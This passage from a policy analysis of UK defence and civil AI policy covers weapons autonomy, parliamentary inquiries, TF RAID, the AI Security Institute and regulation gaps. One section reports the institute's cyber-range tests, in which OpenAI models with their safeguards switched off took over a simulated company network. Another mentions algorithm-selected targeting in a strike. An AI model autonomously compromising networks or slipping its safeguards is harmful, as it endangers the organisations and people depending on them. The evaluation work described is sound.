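The policy allows AI in weapons but opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. Because the involvement need only be "context-appropriate", a person does not have to approve every shot. A ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need to fire faster than anyone can react, in which case the human involvement consists of deciding beforehand when and where the system may fire. This has a precedent in the automatic close-range guns that warships have carried for decades. But the same wording could cover a drone that searches a town for targets its operator has described in advance, where the risk to civilians is far greater.

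The UK makes a firmer promise about nuclear weapons. Humans will keep political control of them at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This rules out letting a machine decide to launch, but still allows AI in warning or planning, where a mistake could mislead the person who decides.

The ministry enforces its AI principles internally. It has had an AI Ethics Advisory Panel since 2021, and in 2024 it added a more detailed rulebook, JSP 936, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Each major defence organisation now has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who oversees compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Government lawyers also review new weapons, as international law requires. These are real checks, but the senior officers belong to the organisations whose systems they oversee,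 and the panel can only advise. The rulebook also came out nearly two and a half years after the principles, so until then staff had no detailed instructions for meeting them.

### Too fast or too slow?

Two parliamentary committees examined military AI and raised opposite concerns. The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems reported in December 2023 and urged the government to "proceed with caution", according to Computer Weekly's coverage of the later Commons report. Peers thought the government's practice did not yet match its stated aims. They asked for an official definition of autonomous weapons, human control at every stage of a weapon's life, and an international effort to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

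In the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (February 2024), ministers declined to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, because states had not agreed on one and a narrow wording could soon be out of date. That is a fair worry, but the ministry had defined AI itself in the strategy, broadly enough to survive several years of rapid change. Without a definition of autonomous weapons, Parliament has no fixed standard for checking the government's assurance that it won't build fully autonomous ones.

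The House of Commons Defence Committee left ethics to the Lords and asked whether the ministry could adopt AI at all. A sub-committee opened the inquiry in December 2023 and took evidence early in 2024, but the July election interrupted it. The new committee completed the inquiry and published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* on 10 January 2025. MPs found a "say-do gap" in which ministers and generals said AI would transform warfare, while the department treated it as a novelty. Few projects had moved from small trials to regular use.

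Witnesses mostly agreed with the strategy's priorities but criticised its delivery. Keith Dear, who submitted evidence, thought the objectives were so vague that it would be hard to tell whether the Ministry of Defence had succeeded. He added that without funded orders and clear specifications, companies had more reason to write sales pitches than to build anything. The ministry had an implementation plan but had not published it. The software company Palantir pointed out that other armed forces were already using several of the capabilities that the strategy had classed as "AI Next".

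Palantir and several other witnesses sold AI to armed forces, and such companies gain if a committee concludes that the ministry should buy more and faster. Still, James Cartlidge, then the procurement minister, conceded that the department was not at the highest level of preparedness in every respect, though he called its rate of progress very good.

The House of Commons Defence Committee blamed part of the gap on scattered responsibility. The ministry had written in the strategy that AI had "no single overall owner" in defence, because every unit would use it. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had their own AI centre and sometimes worked separately on similar problems. The trade body techUK couldn't tell whether the DAIC had authority over these centres. The committee wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, to lead the transformation, and the DAIC to get its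 own premises.

Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, warned against appointing a senior official just for AI, because he expected the appointee to produce conferences and abstract talk. His view fits the evidence fairly well, since the Ministry of Defence already had a specialist unit, a centre and a strategy. It mainly lacked people with the power and money to put working software into service.

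The Refresh had not supplied that money, because about £3 billion of its extra £5 billion went to nuclear work and £1.9 billion to munitions, leaving very little for AI in the armed forces. This was a defensible choice, since Ukraine was firing shells faster than Western factories could make them.

### The taskforce and the new money

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025) came out on 4 April. The Strategic Defence Review, which ministers published that June, changed more. Three external reviewers wrote it for the new Labour government. They made greater use of AI and autonomy in conventional forces an immediate priority and backed a "digital targeting web", due in 2027, to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The government accepted all 62 of their recommendations. As part of a wider reorganisation,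 the DAIC moved into the group under the National Armaments Director, which buys the forces' equipment.

A year later, on 10 June 2026, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID). It reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff and has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. This put the head of the armed forces in charge of at least one part of AI adoption, which is close to what MPs had recommended. The taskforce concentrates on combining intelligence from many sources, mapping the electromagnetic environment (who is transmitting or jamming, and where), automating operational planning, and controlling swarms of drones.

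In a speech that day, the Chief of the Defence Staff praised several projects, including Asgard, which helps soldiers in Estonia make faster decisions (Knighton, 2026, *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*). But he described the military's use of AI as still "small scale and to some extent experimental". That description, four years after the strategy, strongly supports the MPs' criticism, especially as he had every reason to present the forces well. Knighton promised that the taskforce would not be "just another piece of window dressing".

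The DAIC is officially a partner of the taskforce. Knighton said that the two would work together to adopt new models and spread them across defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* page lists the partner as the "Defence AI and Autonomy Centre", so the ministry may have merged the DAIC with the old Autonomy Unit. The taskforce now has much of the DAIC's original job of developing AI projects quickly and expanding them. It also has direct access to senior leaders and freedom to hire and spend, which the DAIC lacked. Ministers would probably not have needed a second body if the DAIC had been able to do this work fast enough.

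The same day, the department's leaders sent all staff a memo, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). Much of it was familiar from 2022, including promises to update the skills framework, connect the department's scattered data and make it easier for small British firms to sell to defence. New items included frontier models at every level of classification and help from Washington in getting access to American ones. A new strategic approach to AI, due later in 2026, would require each area of defence to write an implementation plan, as the 2022 strategy had, but this time the leaders promised measurable work with dates.

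The memo cited the Strategic Defence Review and Ukraine's experience as reasons for acting. IR2021 was no longer among them. By then the war and the rapid improvement in AI models were better reasons to hurry than anything in the 2021 review.

The taskforce has £100 million from the Defence Investment Plan, the government's programme of military spending. Cole and Wilkinson put the plan's allocation for autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion (roughly £5 billion) by 2030. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports £4 billion for autonomy in the 2025 Spending Review and a £900 million purchasing framework, with 26 suppliers, for decision-support AI in the Asgard programme. These sums probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. Even so, this spending addresses Dear's complaint better than any strategy could, because suppliers can now see funded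 demand.

Speed may be harder to achieve. Industry figures told Martin Coulter of the technology site Sifted that complicated bureaucracy and unclear funding still slowed the ministry down. One investor called the taskforce a credible attempt to work at the pace of software, but noted that it relies on a procurement system built for slower work. The taskforce has also lost its political sponsors, since Starmer has left office and John Healey, who set it up with him as defence secretary, is now chancellor. Healey's move could help if he protects its budget.

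### Who checks the systems

Criticism of the safeguards grew as spending rose. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, argued that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt. Cole and Wilkinson called for mandatory testing and for openness about how the armed forces use AI.

Knighton cited the American campaign in the Iran war as proof of what AI can do, because Anthropic's Claude had helped planners find targets faster. Cole and Wilkinson point to an American strike on a school in the same war. An algorithm reportedly picked the target, allegedly from out-of-date data, and the people who should have caught the error did not. Both accounts can be true, since faster targeting leaves less time for checking. If the reports are right, the strike is a problem for the British policy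 too. Making a person answerable for a decision allows blame to be assigned afterwards, but that person may still not know that the data are old. Testing the whole system, including its data and the people who use it under time pressure, is more likely to find such faults before anyone fires.

The ministry already does some of this. Its rulebook binds its own staff, the Model Arena tests suppliers' products, and the June memo committed the department to "explore" rapid testing of any model with the AI Security Institute, the government's civilian testing body. None of this lets outsiders confirm that a particular system passed. Full publication would help an enemy find weaknesses, which is a serious concern, but it applies much less to letting a few security-cleared MPs see the results, as members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already do with secret intelligence.

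Office work raises a milder version of the problem. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported in November 2026, based on a freedom of information request, that the ministry keeps no central record of where staff use AI in writing policy and leaves individuals to verify what it produces. Five months earlier, the ministry's leaders had urged everyone in the department to use AI and told managers to put it in civil servants' objectives. Logging every paragraph that a chatbot tidied up would waste time. But if a widely used model turned out to have a consistent fault, for example in how it summarised treaties, the ministry would have no quick way to find the policies that relied on it.

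## Civil AI policy: from a task force on foundation models to the AI Security Institute

Responsibility for civil AI policy has moved around central government. In June 2021, three months after IR2021, Johnson set up the National Science and Technology Council, a Cabinet committee meant to decide which technologies mattered most and make departments act on the choice. A new Office for Science and Technology Strategy, led by the chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, did the council's staff work. The office was in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. Liz Truss abolished the council in autumn 2022, during her seven weeks as prime minister, and Sunak brought it back.

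In IR2023 the UK government moved the coordinating work to DSIT. The new department absorbed the strategy office, and its secretary of state deputised for the prime minister on the science council and sat permanently on the National Security Council.

DSIT lasted less than three and a half years. Burnham divided its functions among other departments within days of becoming prime minister in July 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, the public sector's use of AI and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, which therefore holds AI policy as of December 2026. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to an enlarged culture department, and science and innovation went to the business department.

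A new AI Taskforce now directs the strategy. Lord Vallance, a former science minister, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet (Stanciuc, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*, 2026). Coordination is back in the Cabinet Office, where Johnson put it in 2021, and Vallance again has a leading role.

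Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that Burnham had scattered technology policy across government and that experts were divided over the change. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) warned that putting AI in one department and data in another would make good decisions harder. That seems right for public services, where an AI tool for hospitals depends on the records it can read. However, a unit beside the prime minister can settle disputes between departments, whereas DSIT had to do so as one department among many. The clearest loss is a secretary of state who dealt only with science and technology and had a guaranteed place in national security discussions.

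### The National AI Strategy

Ministers published the ten-year National AI Strategy in September 2021, and IR2023 listed it among the strategies supporting the 2021 review. The strategy aimed to invest in the long-term needs of AI, such as skills, data and computing power; to spread the benefits across industries and regions; and to govern the technology well.

Most of the domestic programme came from an earlier document, the *AI Roadmap*, which the AI Council, a committee of outside experts advising ministers, published in January 2021, two months before IR2021. Its 16 recommendations included a national AI strategy, long-term research funding, AI training at every level of education, and better access to data and computing. Four days before IR2021 came out, ministers announced that they would write the strategy.

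The influence of IR2021 is easier to see in the AI strategy's sections on security and foreign policy. Officials adopted the superpower language, discussed AI alongside the new powers to screen foreign investment, and promised to help shape global technical standards. They also wrote that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", a highly capable system whose goals conflict with people's. Without IR2021, the UK would almost certainly still have had an AI strategy, probably in the same year and with much the same domestic measures.

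### Supercomputers: promised, cancelled, revived

In the strategy, the government promised to study how much computing power British AI needed. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who also worked at Google, led the resulting review, published in March 2023. It put the UK's share of global supercomputing capacity at 1.3%, with no British machine in the world's top 25.

Days later, the Budget included about £900 million for an "exascale" supercomputer, able to do a billion billion calculations a second, and for the AI Research Resource, a group of machines for AI researchers. In October 2023, ministers chose Edinburgh for the exascale machine. Bristol got the largest part of the AI resource, Isambard-AI, which cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips.

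Labour won the general election in July 2024. A month later it withdrew £1.3 billion of planned computing funding, of which £800 million was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource. Ministers said their predecessors had announced the projects without budgeting for them. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer.

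The new government soon changed its mind. It had asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak organise his AI summit, for a plan to help Britain benefit more from AI. Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 made 50 recommendations, and ministers accepted nearly all of them. They included a twentyfold increase in public AI computing by 2030, "AI Growth Zones" where data centres could get planning permission and electricity faster, and a unit to give Britain a stake in leading AI companies. In June 2025 ministers promised another £1 billion for AI computing and revived the Edinburgh supercomputer project with up to £750 million.

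Isambard-AI escaped the cuts because its money was already committed. It opened fully in July 2025, when it ranked 11th among the world's supercomputers. That is an improvement on 2023, and it gives universities and small companies access to computing power they could not otherwise afford. But it is too small to train a rival to the best American models. The first Colossus data centre, which Elon Musk's company xAI opened in 2024, started with about 100,000 comparable chips, roughly 18 times as many as Isambard-AI has.

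The record on consistency is poor, though better than the cancellation alone suggests, because two governments of different parties ended up wanting nearly the same machines. Edinburgh still lost ten months and at least £50 million of its budget, and researchers could not plan around a computer that ministers might cancel. Neither review prevented this, because neither set a budget that the Treasury had to honour. The revival also owed more to Clifford's plan and worldwide competition for chips than to the superpower aim Labour had inherited from its opponents.

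### How the task force changed its job

The task force is the most important AI commitment in IR2023. In March 2023 the UK government said the task force would bring together experts from government and industry, report to the prime minister and the DSIT secretary, advise ministers directly, and have the power to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models". One of its first jobs was to set out options for investment that would benefit society and the economy. The announcement didn't mention the dangers of AI.

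On 24 April 2023 Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, gave the Foundation Model Taskforce £100 million. They compared it to the Vaccine Taskforce, a small expert team whose money and access to the prime minister had helped it buy Covid vaccines quickly. (Burnham's government made the same comparison for its AI Taskforce in 2026.) The Foundation Model Taskforce was still meant to build up British capability and try out the technology in public services, but ministers now also spoke of making the models safe and reliable.

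Over the next few weeks, warnings about AI became much harder for politicians to ignore. An open letter had already called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in May to speak freely about the risks. Later that month the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak met all three in Downing Street.

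In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to chair the task force. Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, had recently written a widely read *Financial Times* essay against the race to build "God-like AI". Under him, the team's main work shifted from building British models to researching the risks of the most advanced models anywhere. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and kept its £100 million, its access to the prime minister and its freedom to hire quickly from AI companies. Sunak and the researchers who had alarmed him drove the change in focus, which nothing in IR2023 had suggested.

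Sunak then hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release.

During the summit, Sunak turned the task force's research team into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The task force's other responsibilities, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI, stayed with DSIT as ordinary policy work. The institute had grown out of IR2023's promise of sovereign capability but was no longer responsible for it.

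IR2023 still affected the timing. Sunak had a funded team he could redirect, so the institute opened less than eight months after the Refresh. Without the task force, he would probably have created something similar, because the United States announced its own institute during the same summit. But the UK body would have had to recruit from scratch and might not have been running before he lost the 2024 election.

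On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Labour's science secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its staff would concentrate on threats such as cyber attacks, crime and the use of AI to help make chemical or biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Ministers wanted to look friendly to AI companies and were dealing with a Trump administration that disliked talk of AI safety. Three days before the renaming, Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

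The institute's name probably changed more than its work did, because it had tested models for cyber and weapons risks from the start. Replacing "safety" with "security" also brought its public role closer to that of a national security body, which better suits the review the institute came from.

The government revived the aim of sovereign capability through a separate unit, Sovereign AI, which Clifford had proposed. It received five times as much money as the task force, which had a broader remit.

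### Testing the models of other countries

The institute now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). In one part of its work, testers let a model attack a cyber range, a simulated computer network, to see how far the model gets without putting a real company at risk.

On 1 December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes how two OpenAI models performed on the hardest range the institute had built. Both models took over the simulated company's network without human help in every completed run. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this took five hours. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

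The conditions favoured the attackers because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. Ministers can therefore learn from the results what the models can do, but not whether a criminal using the public version could break into a well-defended bank. The results are still valuable because the government could use its own staff to check OpenAI's "Critical" cyber risk rating for both models.

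This is a kind of sovereign capability, close to the minimum that Finkelstein proposed, since the UK understands products it can't make, but it depends on the companies that make them. Narayan told MPs in October that officials had spent weeks working with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. They succeeded, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But ministers wanted "assured access" in 2023, and access that takes weeks of diplomacy to keep falls short of that.

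### Leading the world on regulation

In IR2021, the UK government also aimed to lead on the rules for new technology. The Refresh called this "regulatory diplomacy", meaning work with other countries on rules, norms and standards. A country with an early and workable system of its own would have more to offer in such talks.

The white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* came out 16 days after IR2023. Existing regulators would apply five principles within their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to challenge a decision. The medicines regulator, for instance, would deal with AI in medical devices, and the data protection regulator with personal information. Ministers decided against a new law or regulator. They feared that a detailed law would soon be out of date and would drive companies away.

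That approach was reasonable for a tool that reads X-rays but worked less well for foundation models, which can be dangerous before anyone puts them to a particular use and which no existing regulator was responsible for. Sunak's government accepted in February 2024 that the most capable general-purpose systems would eventually need binding rules. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's planned laws, repeated the intention, but ministers did not follow it with an AI bill.

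*Guardrails for growth*, which MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, reports that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI, the most capable models. The AI Security Institute isn't a regulator, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. If a company thinks a model is safe and the institute disagrees, nobody has a clear legal power to stop the release. The committee listed ten gaps, including no legal right to examine models, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no protection for whistleblowers.

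Ministers have not decided how to respond. Breese (2026) described, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, a government that presented itself as a global leader but struggled to agree on how far the rules should go. Four days later, on 12 October, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

The closest thing to an AI law is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly protects essential services such as health, energy and water. The government proposed it on 19 October to find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules and consultation would come later. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) interprets the clause much more broadly,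 as a power to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a clause written for cyber incidents can give ministers wide discretion and leave the limits to later regulations. It would still be difficult to inspect a company in California without cooperation from the company or the US government.

Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the bill was still before Parliament in late November, when the Commons considered changes from the Lords. Even if the amendment becomes law, a power aimed at cyber incidents would fill only some of the committee's ten gaps.

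On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a wider law, saying it was "not as easy" as passing an act and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty. He argued mainly that companies might respond by withholding their best models from Britain. Constantin adds that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created, which would leave it with less to test.

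Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The European Union's experience supports his case, since it passed its AI Act in 2024 and American companies still sell there. But the EU has about 450 million people, more than six times as many as the UK, so companies have more to lose by leaving. Even so, Meta held back some of its models from Europe in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. The UK, as a smaller market, should take Reynolds's worry seriously, but the worry is a stronger argument against strict conditions on release than against requirements to report incidents or protect whistleblowers, which would place little burden on companies.

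Measured against the 2021 ambition, the UK has led on testing and on bringing governments together, while the EU has written the more influential law. Reynolds's objection that no country can regulate alone would be much weaker if other governments adopted the same rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is now asking for evidence on how the UK could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety.
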